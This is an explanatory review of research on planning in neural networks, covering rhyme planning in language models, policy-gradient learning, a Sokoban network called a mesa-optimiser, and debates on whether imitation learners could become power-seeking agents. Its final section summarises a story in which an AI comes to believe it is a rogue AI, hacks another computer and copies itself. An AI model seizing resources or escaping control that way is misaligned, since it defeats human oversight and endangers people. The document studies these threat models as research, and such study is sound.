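In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but influence the next word only at certain points, usually toward the end of the second line. In four couplets, the researchers copied just these heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations. In one couplet, a house of reddish brick stood for years "enduring every trick" without steering and "enduring sun and rain" with it. The heads affected the choice between "every" and "sun",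 one or two words before the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues also steered models toward one of two possible answers to a question, such as "an elephant" or "a whale" for "What large mammal is endangered?" Steering toward "whale" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often before they named the animal. The article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

This is weaker evidence than Hanna and Ameisen's article experiment. The questions used to find the "whale" direction all have answers that begin with "a", so the direction might carry the article as well as the noun. A smaller experiment partly addresses this problem. Given a prompt saying that there were seven keys and four were lost, Gemma 3 27B would normally answer that there "are 3" left. With steering toward answers of one, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers inserted "is" without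 steering, it never wrote "1". So the steering must have carried the number and not just the verb, though it could have carried both separately.

### Information that is present but unused

Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested by intervening at the last word of the first line, but only a few by intervening at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Claude Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* examined this difference in 14 models, including one with 70 billion parameters, by comparing the information probes can detect in a model with the information the model uses.

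The probes had to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. A probe looking eight tokens ahead did much better at the line break of a couplet than in ordinary text, where it did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, it also did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. By the standards of the earlier probing studies, these results would have been evidence of planning in all three families.

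The researchers then patched activations between couplets. For a first line ending in "doom", for example, they copied in activations from a version ending in "dread", and the model finished with "a creaking bed". The table gives the share of samples that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
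| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used what was stored at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, its influence dropped sharply and that of the line break rose, peaking at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only the information these heads carried between the two positions produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, whereas changing random sets of heads had no effect.

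In the other models, the line break probably encodes the rhyme because it attends to the word just before it, and later positions don't use that information. Size alone can't explain why Gemma-3-27B is different, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger and doesn't use it either. The patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs at the best layer. A separate steering experiment with more data gave the same pattern across the three largest models.

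Even Gemma-3-27B can get the rhyme from either the line break or the last word. Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the line break, to the last word, or to both. Blocking both prevented the model from rhyming well. Blocking only one did little damage, although the lines led up to the rhyme best when the model could attend to both.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what steering at the last word of the first line proves. Such steering can change the rhyme even in a model that has no plan and simply looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme. If we change the activations on "doom" to resemble those on "dread", this model will look back, find "dread" and write "bed", as it would if we had edited the prompt. The look-back circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 works this way.

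The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information represented there was added by the model. If patching the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, the model uses that information. The results for Haiku and Gemma-3-27B are therefore better evidence of forward planning than the results for the other models.

That leaves backward planning in the other models, where the two groups' tests measure different things. For the couplet about the brick house, Hanna and Ameisen's test would compare "enduring every" with "enduring sun and" while still steering the model toward *-ain*. A model steered that strongly could finish the first with "pain" about as easily as it finishes the second with "rain", so the test would find no difference. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the steering before they ask the model for the last word. The model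 then has only the second line to predict from, and "sun and" makes "rain" much more likely than "every" does.

Regeneration can therefore detect weaker preparation, but it also sets a lower standard, since a line passes if it makes the right family of rhymes more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen required the steered line to suit the new rhyme better than a line written for a different one. Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, and their results are compatible if the rhyme influences a few words near the end of the line but doesn't determine how the line is built. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B are consistent with this, since they mostly act toward the end of the line.

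"Plan" also means different things in these studies. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words. Maar and colleagues mostly steered models toward a sound shared by dozens of words. When they tried to make a model choose between the rhyming words "light" and "night", steering changed the probabilities by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

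*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), the newest of these studies, adds to the doubts about open models. It repeated the Haiku experiment on several of them with the same kind of transcoder. In all 247 pairs of prompts where the intervention had any effect, it worked only at the last token of the prompt, not at the line break. Features that anticipated the rhyme were also no more common at the line break than elsewhere. In Haiku, by contrast, the intervention worked only at the line break. The open models' results are what we would expect if they choose a rhyme when they get to it.

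Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Haiku is different, because the model is closed. The original result also rests on a small number of poems. Research on Gemma-3-27B, which did not rely on transcoders, gives that result some independent support. It shows that a language model can learn to store a rhyme at the line break and use it.

### How long are the plans?

In these studies, the longest plan with causal evidence covers one line of a couplet, or about eight tokens. In the Haiku example, the model represents "rabbit" at the line break and writes it as the seventh word of the next line. Changing the representation changes both the word and the line that leads to it. In Gemma 3 27B, the evidence covers a similar distance but concerns the sound of the rhyme. Steering at the line break changes the rhyme, and in the regeneration test the new lines lead to the changed rhyme. For specific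 words in prose, the evidence covers only short phrases such as "in the night".

Some results suggest longer plans but don't show that the model uses them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation on the prompt contains about each token it will write. For text from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. For models trained to find paths through a graph, the amount of information remained high for later tokens too, especially the last. Like a probe, this statistical measure can't show that the information affects what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen make the same objection to work that decodes the topic of a paragraph the model is about to begin.

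Maar and colleagues mention another possible case of planning. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write a chain of reasoning that arrives at it, which might mean that they choose the answer first and then write many sentences to justify it. But the hint stays in the prompt, so the model can look back at it while writing each step, just as it can with "doom" when choosing a rhyme. To show that the model carries a plan, researchers would have to change its representation of the answer after it reads the hint and see whether the reasoning changes direction.

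Planning in one task also doesn't imply a general ability to plan. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head matters more. Hanna and Ameisen find separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning lowers the loss most. Models have to choose between "a" and "an" much more often than they have to finish a couplet.

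## Do policy-gradient methods learn to plan without building a predictive model?

Policy-gradient methods train a network to act by making actions more likely when high rewards followed them. The update doesn't require the network to predict an action's consequences. Even so, some networks trained this way have learned to plan, and researchers now know a good deal about how one of them does it. Training a network to predict uses almost the same gradient, but the consequences of the network's own outputs can't affect that gradient.

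### The REINFORCE update

A policy gives a probability to each action in each state. If a program follows the policy from start to finish, it produces an episode τ, with a total reward *G*(τ). We want to increase the average total reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

The probability of an episode depends on both the policy π and the environment:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

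The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero. That leaves only the policy's terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\, G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

This is why the method needs no model. The environment determines which episodes occur, but its transition probabilities drop out of the formula, so a program can estimate the gradient by running the policy and recording what happens. An action also can't affect rewards that came before it, so we can weight each action by *G<sub>t</sub>*, the return that followed it. The result is the update known as REINFORCE, where η is the size of the step:

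$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

(Discounting later rewards changes the weights but not the argument.)

In the four-state problem, going from A to B returns 0.9 and going from A to C returns 8.1. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number θ and goes to C with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). At θ = 0, *p* is 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − *p* = 0.5 for C and −*p* = −0.5 for B. Let η be 0.1.

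If the policy goes to C, θ changes by 0.1 × 8.1 × 0.5 = 0.405, and the probability of C rises to 0.60. If it goes to B, θ changes by 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.045, and the probability of C falls to 0.49. A trip to B makes B more likely, even though B is the worse choice, because any positive return increases the probability of the action that preceded it. But trips to C have a much larger effect, so the average change is 0.18 in C's favour, and after enough episodes the policy almost always goes to C. It has then learned the rule "at A, go to C" without representing D.

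### The prediction gradient has the same form

Gradient descent on the next-token loss gives this update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is REINFORCE with the return replaced by a weight of one, and the network's own actions replaced by recorded tokens. Suppose we have records of many travellers at A, 70% of whom went to B. At θ = 0, each record of B changes θ by −0.05 and each record of C changes it by 0.05. The probability of B settles at 0.7, where the changes from the two kinds of record balance, regardless of what the travellers earned.

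Changing only one of the two features gives a different result again. If the network sampled its own actions but gave each a weight of one, it would learn nothing on average, because probabilities always add up to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0$$

If it used the travellers' records but weighted each record by its return, the probability of C would settle at 0.79 instead of 0.3. That probability would then depend on the consequences of actions, but only of the actions the travellers took.

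Wu and colleagues' decomposition showed that in next-token training, the loss on a later token can train earlier computation, but it can't make an earlier prediction more likely because of the text it would lead to. In REINFORCE, a later reward multiplies the gradient of an earlier action's log-probability, so training can make an action more likely because of its effects.

### What a value function adds

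The two possible updates in the example point in opposite directions, which makes learning slow. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes the general difficulty as separating skill from luck. A common remedy is to learn a value function *v*, which estimates the average return from a state, and subtract it from the return:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \big(G_t - v(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

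At A, the average return is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.5. Subtracting it from each return gives a trip to C a weight of 3.6 and a trip to B a weight of −3.6. Either trip then changes θ by 0.18, so the noise has disappeared. By the identity above, subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

A value function's estimate can also replace the rewards from the rest of an episode. If the network already estimates that C is worth 9, it can credit the step to C without waiting for the reward at D. In this arrangement, researchers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic.

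The critic makes predictions, but each one is a single number. A value of 9 for C doesn't indicate that D comes next, or that C would be worthless if the path to D closed. We couldn't use the critic to work out the consequences of an action, so it isn't a world model in the sense used here.

### What the method assumes in place of a model

Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why learning to act is harder than learning to predict. A predictor gets its gradient directly from the data, which show what the right output was. An agent sees only the reward for what it did, not which of its actions deserve the credit or what other actions would have earned. Demski compares this to a company that has earned 100,000 in a quarter and must decide whether to reward or punish its chief executive. Policy gradient is like paying the executive a share of the earnings. Some payments will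 reward bad decisions, but over enough quarters these mistakes should cancel out.

They cancel out only if similar situations keep coming up, which Demski calls an ergodicity assumption. In practice, researchers also divide experience into episodes, so that a reward in one game can't be due to a move in another, and they often use simulators that can run the policy millions of times. Demski regards these conditions as models in a loose sense, because they strongly restrict which actions could have caused which rewards. But the designers make these assumptions, and the network doesn't have to represent them.

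Demski also conjectured that learning to act always depends on a separate part that learns to predict, as the actor depends on the critic in actor-critic methods. A commenter offered REINFORCE as a counterexample. Demski replied that REINFORCE relies on episodes, and the commenter suggested a version without them, in which each reward counts less for actions further in the past. Demski tentatively agreed that this version could learn to act directly, since it would sometimes give an action too little credit but at other times too much. So learning to act does not seem to require learning to predict in general, though this method may still need an environment in which situations recur.

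### A network that learned to plan from rewards

DRC, a recurrent network from Guez and colleagues, learned Sokoban through a policy-gradient update that subtracted a value function from the return. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. The training loss had no term for predicting the puzzle's next state.

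The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for each square of the puzzle and combines them with those of neighbouring squares. Information can therefore spread from square to square, much as the reward at D spread back to A in the layered network.

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and a recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74%. A value iteration network, which has a planning calculation built in, solved only 56%. DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% when Guez and colleagues tested it on levels with seven.

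Making the trained DRC network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve with the extra time. Guez and colleagues concluded that DRC refines a solution over repeated steps, but they studied only its behaviour.

### Finding and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al.) looks for plans in DRC's activations. It requires evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

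They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the player would step onto it later in the level and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Since the answer for most squares is "never", the researchers used a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, with a maximum of 1. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's summary of the work, gives scores above 0.8 for the player's moves and above 0.86 for the boxes. Probes given the puzzle itself, instead of the network's activations, scored about 0.2 for moves and 0.25 for boxes.

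Together, the probes' predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, the routes predicted the agent's later behavior steadily better. In some levels, the probes first showed a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then a longer one that worked. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, although the evidence comes from selected examples.

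To test whether the network acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added a direction for the first step of the long route. They left the later steps of the long route alone, so the network had to fill them in. The table shows how often it then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random directions of similar size:

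| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded fairly often, and their success varied widely between attempts, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the network. The directions from the trained probes still did much better in every layer.

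Bush and colleagues also examined 50 versions of the network saved during early training. The better the probes could read a plan in a version, the more extra levels that version solved when it was given extra time to compute. We would expect this if the extra time helps because the network uses it to improve its plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested similar probes on ordinary difficult levels. One probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations to favour a different push produced that push 49% of the time. Many of the failed pushes would have trapped a box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box. Where an inserted move leads therefore affects whether the network makes it.

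The network had also learned to take more time to plan. It often walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained a version that paid a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it spent more of this time standing still. Walking in circles slightly reduces the immediate reward but makes the network more likely to solve the level. REINFORCE can teach this behaviour because it credits earlier steps with later reward.

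### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further and worked out part of the algorithm from the weights. Each of DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 represent planned paths. For example, if a "box moves right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. Some channels represent moves in the near future and others later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

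To check this, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

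The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. In each pass, its weights copy an active path channel to the next square in the direction of the move. Another set of weights lets a path turn, but these are weaker, so paths tend to go straight when they can. Walls produce negative activations. If a path runs into a wall, the same weights carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few steps, and another path can replace it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

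The researchers used this account to get DRC to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where paths are short. They did this by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

In a conference presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the network could no longer settle on a plan after they removed the weights through which directions suppress each other. Removing the negative activations made it plan as if a wall weren't there. The researchers call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

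DRC builds and discards candidate paths, which is good evidence that it searches. There is less evidence that it scores those paths against an internal objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The earlier Sokoban study, by many of the same researchers, found no representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans. The competition between directions selects among paths, but the presentation describes it only as "sort of a value function".

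### Does the network have a world model?

The weights that extend a path represent where a box will be after each push, and the negative activations at walls represent which pushes are impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues describe both as part of a learned transition model. Bush writes more cautiously that the network's implicit model is "not a true world model", because it doesn't approximate everything about how the puzzle changes. The model still includes enough to lay out a series of moves and predict where the boxes will go.

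An experiment by Chung and colleagues suggests that such a network can be selective about what it represents. They marked a random empty square in each level, which had no effect on the game, and trained a separate network to predict whether the player would stand on that square within five steps. Access to DRC's activations didn't improve these predictions, although it had improved predictions of the next five moves. Chung and colleagues think DRC may ignore the mark because it doesn't affect the reward. A network trained to predict the whole picture would have to represent the mark.

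So DRC plans with a partial model that it learned because the model helped it earn rewards. This may depend on its design, since a grid of activations that exchange information with their neighbours suits a puzzle on a grid. But Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a version of DRC that played a small Pac-Man game. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

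### Competence at many goals requires a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training, so it also covers an imitation learner whose copied actions meet the goals well enough.

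The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its transition probabilities must stay fixed, every state must be reachable from every other, and there must be at least two actions. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and always chooses the same action for the same input. A goal can require up to *n* subgoals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the agent's choices can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

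$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. If the agent can only guarantee half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to 0.14. If *n* is 5,001 and δ = 0, the limit falls to 0.01. The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If *P* is 0.001 and *n* is 51, the error could be about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

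The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light with probability 0.3, and we want to recover that number from the agent's choices. We give the agent a goal with two options, both of which require pulling the lever ten times. In the first, the light must come on at most *r* times, and in the second, it must come on more than *r* times. If the options begin with different actions, the agent's first action shows which it has chosen.

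For *r* = 2, the light comes on at most twice with probability 0.38, so a good agent chooses "more than 2". For *r* = 3, the light comes on at most three times with probability 0.65, so it chooses "at most 3". We can infer from the switch between 2 and 3 that the probability of the light coming on with each pull is between about 0.27 and 0.36. More pulls would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise.

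The theorem holds only for goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal concerns only the next state, the transition probabilities can't be inferred from even a perfect agent's choices. For example, to make a light come on at the next step, the agent only has to know which of two levers is more likely to work, not how likely either one is.

They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

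It is too strong to assume that realistic agents are competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that, for any fixed standard of performance, an agent that isn't optimal will fall short on some goal. But the paper also shows that if the agent does well on a particular set of goals involving one transition, its model of that transition must be accurate. Richens and colleagues' proof likewise uses only a small set of goals. An agent might therefore have an accurate model of the parts of its environment that its goals depend on and a poor one elsewhere.

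*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's choices determine the transition probabilities, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan. Their theorem would also apply to an enormous table that lists a good action for every goal and history, although the table computes nothing. The theorem doesn't apply directly to DRC, which always pursues the same goal and never receives one as input. The evidence that DRC plans comes from its activations and weights.

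### Why a good predictor need not contain an agent

The theorem shows that if an agent already pursues goals, its behaviour encodes a world model. The converse, that anything with a good enough world model must contain an agent, doesn't follow.

Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their theorem shows how to recover the world model from a policy and a goal. Each inference needs two of the three to get the third, so a world model alone determines neither a goal nor a policy.

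In the four-state problem, raising the reward at B from 1 to 20 changes the best choice at A from C to B but doesn't change the map of where each choice leads. A predictor that has learned the map perfectly can compute the result of each choice without ranking them. In Richens and colleagues' test environment, a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities would be a perfect world model by their definition, but it would contain no rule for choosing actions.

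The argument that a predictor contains an agent therefore needs another premise to explain where the goal comes from and how it gains control of the outputs. Human text and chess games reflect goals that a predictor can represent, but the theorem doesn't address whether representing a goal could lead a network to pursue it.

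## Does modelling a planner put an agent inside the predictor?

A predictor of human behaviour has to model people, and people have goals. If modelling a goal could lead a network to pursue it, or to pursue a distorted version of it, we would have the missing premise. Four of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer in their paper, which appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, take this route. They start from planners that the predictor models. (The other two, about directing attention and deceptive alignment, start from the predictor's own reasoning.)

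### The general case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter first ask whether an advanced imitation learner, trained to copy humans, would gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation because it would be easy to tell apart from a human, and training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from one. They conclude that anyone who expects a catastrophe needs an unusually careful argument.

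The more often the inhuman behaviour comes up, the more strongly training penalises it. Suppose a network gives 1% of its probability, in every situation, to things no human would do. This raises its average loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, which training can detect and reduce. If the network does this in only one situation in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.00000001 nats, and training will probably never remove the behaviour. The general case therefore depends on the network imitating people well even in situations that were rare or absent in training, which a low training loss doesn't guarantee.

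In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who agreed with its conclusion disputed the premise about control. The critic argued that no human has controlled humanity because no human has had the means, so history is little evidence of what people would do if they had them. Imitation data contain no examples of a person with that much power. Someone replied that money has diminishing returns, and that a person with 10 million dollars would have little desire to take risks to reach 10 trillion. The critic thought many people would take the 10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could get it and keep it, and said it would be surprising if fewer than 10% did.

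The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. The critic was also fairly confident that most people wouldn't wipe out humanity, but pointed out that this is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed a person in that position.

The critic expected imitation to be safe because imitators wouldn't have godlike powers. A faithful copy of a person has human abilities as well as human motives. But a company could run thousands of copies at once, each much faster than human thought. Even if each copy did just what a person would do, together they might have more power than any person has had. We would then know little from the training data about how the people they imitate would use that much power.

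### Simulating someone who reasons from ends to means

Means-end reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out in a short post in 2023 that a system able to simulate it must also be able to do it. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument for danger by adding a second step:

1. An imitator that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain something that can reason this way.
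2. The part that does this reasoning will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, so it will.

The chess experiments give the first step some support, because researchers found representations of later moves inside Leela's network that affect its choice of the first move.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the argument confuses two kinds of reasoning. People's means-end reasoning is often quite good but a bit lazy. A more ruthless kind would consider every resource that anyone could ever seize. A predictor of people needs to simulate only the human kind, and nobody has explained why the other would help it.

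Their main objection applies to both. A planning routine needs inputs:

$$\text{plan} = R(\text{goal},\ \text{available actions},\ \text{model of their effects})$$

In their example, the goal is to manufacture computers, the available actions are keystrokes, and the model includes the fact that keystrokes can send emails and access a bank account. The routine returns a list of keystrokes, and its only effect so far is to change some values in the machine's memory. No computers get made unless someone presses the keys.

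Suppose a network is trained on a record of everything a purchasing manager types. It might infer the manager's goal and compute a plan to email a chip supplier for a quote, transfer a deposit, and then write to an assembly plant. To predict the next keystroke, it also has to account for the manager's habits. If the manager usually forgets deposits, the network should predict that the manager will forget this one, even though the plan fails without it. The network uses the plan as evidence about what the manager will type.

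For the computation itself to carry out a plan, the routine would need different inputs: a set of actions that consist of writing values into the computer's memory, and a model of what those values lead to. The routine would then act by writing down its answer. But the manager chooses among keystrokes, so a routine with these inputs would not help the network predict the manager. The first step therefore gives us no reason to expect such a routine.

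This reply is weaker when the network's outputs have effects. Many language models now run inside a program that carries out what they write and adds the results to their input. Here, the program would press each predicted key and show the network the resulting screen. Suppose the network predicts an email asking for a quote, the program sends it, and the supplier answers that the chips are out of stock. The manager would probably try another supplier, so the network predicts an email to one, and the program sends that too. The whole system now buys parts, gets around obstacles and may end up with computers. The network's plan takes effect because the program presses the keys, even though nobody has changed the network's weights or given the planning routine new inputs.

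Even so, the second step doesn't follow. The goal comes from the network's inference about the manager, so a different prompt would lead to a different goal. If the manager would never defraud a supplier, accurate predictions won't include fraud. If the network is connected to tools, we can no longer assume that the plans will have no effect outside it. Safety then depends on whom the network is modelling and how accurately.

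Tools also make accurate modelling harder. Each output becomes part of the next input, so one odd keystroke can lead to a situation that no manager's records contain. And if the record shows someone answering every email within a second, a good predictor might infer that an AI is typing rather than a manager.

### A planner simpler than the person

A network might also model a person's planning slightly wrongly, and the error might be dangerous. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, makes this argument in three steps:

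1. If we train a flexible model that favours simple explanations to imitate human decisions, it should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning.
2. We shouldn't expect it to learn exactly the right process.
3. Imitation learning might therefore produce an AI whose planning isn't aligned with ours. It would probably have instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, and be dangerous.

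For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, or want more of something only up to a point. The network might learn the planning without the limit. Krueger later commented that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. In Cohen and Hutter's version, "accomplish X" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". If the simpler description fits some of the actions in the data, the network may accomplish X optimally in similar situations.

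Let *O* be the hypothesis that the person acts optimally and *H* the hypothesis that the person acts like a human. A predictor that follows Bayes' rule compares them like this:

$$\frac{P(O \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{P(H \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(H)} \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_t \mid O)}{P(a_t \mid H)}$$

Here each *a* is an observed action. Suppose *O* takes 100 fewer bits to describe than *H*, so it starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰. If each action is half as likely under *O* as under *H*, the advantage disappears after 100 actions, and after 200 actions *H* is ahead by 2¹⁰⁰. A single action that is impossible under *O* eliminates *O*.

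In an online exchange, a critic argued against Krueger that if a person planned well enough to take over the world for some goal, we would expect to see them do it. People don't, so a Bayesian predictor quickly drops the hypothesis that they plan that well. Cohen and Hutter make the same point in their paper, noting that even very thorough human work, such as manufacturing ever smaller chips, looks nothing like first taking over the world to be sure of success.

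Krueger called this a very good argument but hadn't decided how decisive it was. He thought a deep network might learn less like a Bayesian predictor and more through a series of sudden insights, with some memorisation in between. It might discover planning first and the limits and heuristics of human planning only later, and the period between the two would be dangerous.

Evidence from small networks doesn't suggest this order. For example, transformers trained on star-shaped graphs learned a simple heuristic before they learned to plan. That is only one artificial task, and large models may develop differently. Even if they do, a network training on fixed text can't affect anything with its predictions, so the window would matter mainly if someone used the network before training had closed it.

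Krueger's example of a missing limit is harder to answer, because a limit shows up in the data only when it changes what the person does. If every recorded task takes less than a week, someone who plans a month ahead and someone who plans without any limit may make the same choices. If they do, every ratio in the product is 1, and the data don't reduce the simpler hypothesis's advantage.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and that attributing most actions to ordinary humans but a few special kinds to optimal planners would be cumbersome. This reply would fail if all the actions were optimal, but they doubt that anyone could collect such a dataset, since people can't generally recognise optimal actions. They also think an advanced learning algorithm will probably find a better explanation if it requires only a small change. Their reply is convincing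 for a language model trained on text about people's working lives, holidays and retirements, but less so for a network trained only on short warehouse tasks and then used for something longer.

Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that the errors might be fairly harmless, and that designers could choose models that can't easily learn to plan. But he thought the human might know things about the situation that the imitator doesn't, in which case the imitator might find a very different solution.

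### The simulator view

Many people think of a language model as a simulator of characters. From the text so far, the model infers what kind of person might be writing or speaking, and it continues as that person would. We can write its prediction as an average over characters *c*:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_c P(c \mid x_{\le t})\, P(x_{t+1} \mid c, x_{\le t})$$

If a text might come from a doctor or from someone selling a fake cure, the model gives some weight to each possibility, and the next sentence shifts the weights. Both characters have goals, but the model can represent those goals without sharing them.

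Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list many things a language model might be, including a simulator of humans, a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run, and a deceptive agent that wants power. They agree with the pseudonymous writer Janus, who developed the simulator view, that people can steer a predictor toward many different aims. But they think it implausible that a model, at least a larger one, simulates only one person at a time. What someone writes depends on their surroundings, so the model also has to represent other people and things, probably in less detail the further they are from the writer.

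### Continuing a story about a dangerous AI

If a model can simulate any character, it can simulate a dangerous AI. Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) imagines how this might go wrong:

1. A system called HQU trains on many tasks, including text prediction, and comes to represent itself as an agent in a world.
2. It reads about Clippy, a fictional AI that turns on humanity to make paperclips, and notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It gives the idea "I am Clippy" a probability of perhaps 0.001%.
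3. It imagines Clippy taking over the world and setting its own reward. The reward would be so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy shifts HQU's choices toward what Clippy would do.
4. It treats those choices as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability rises to 0.1% and keeps growing, and HQU hacks into another computer and copies itself there.

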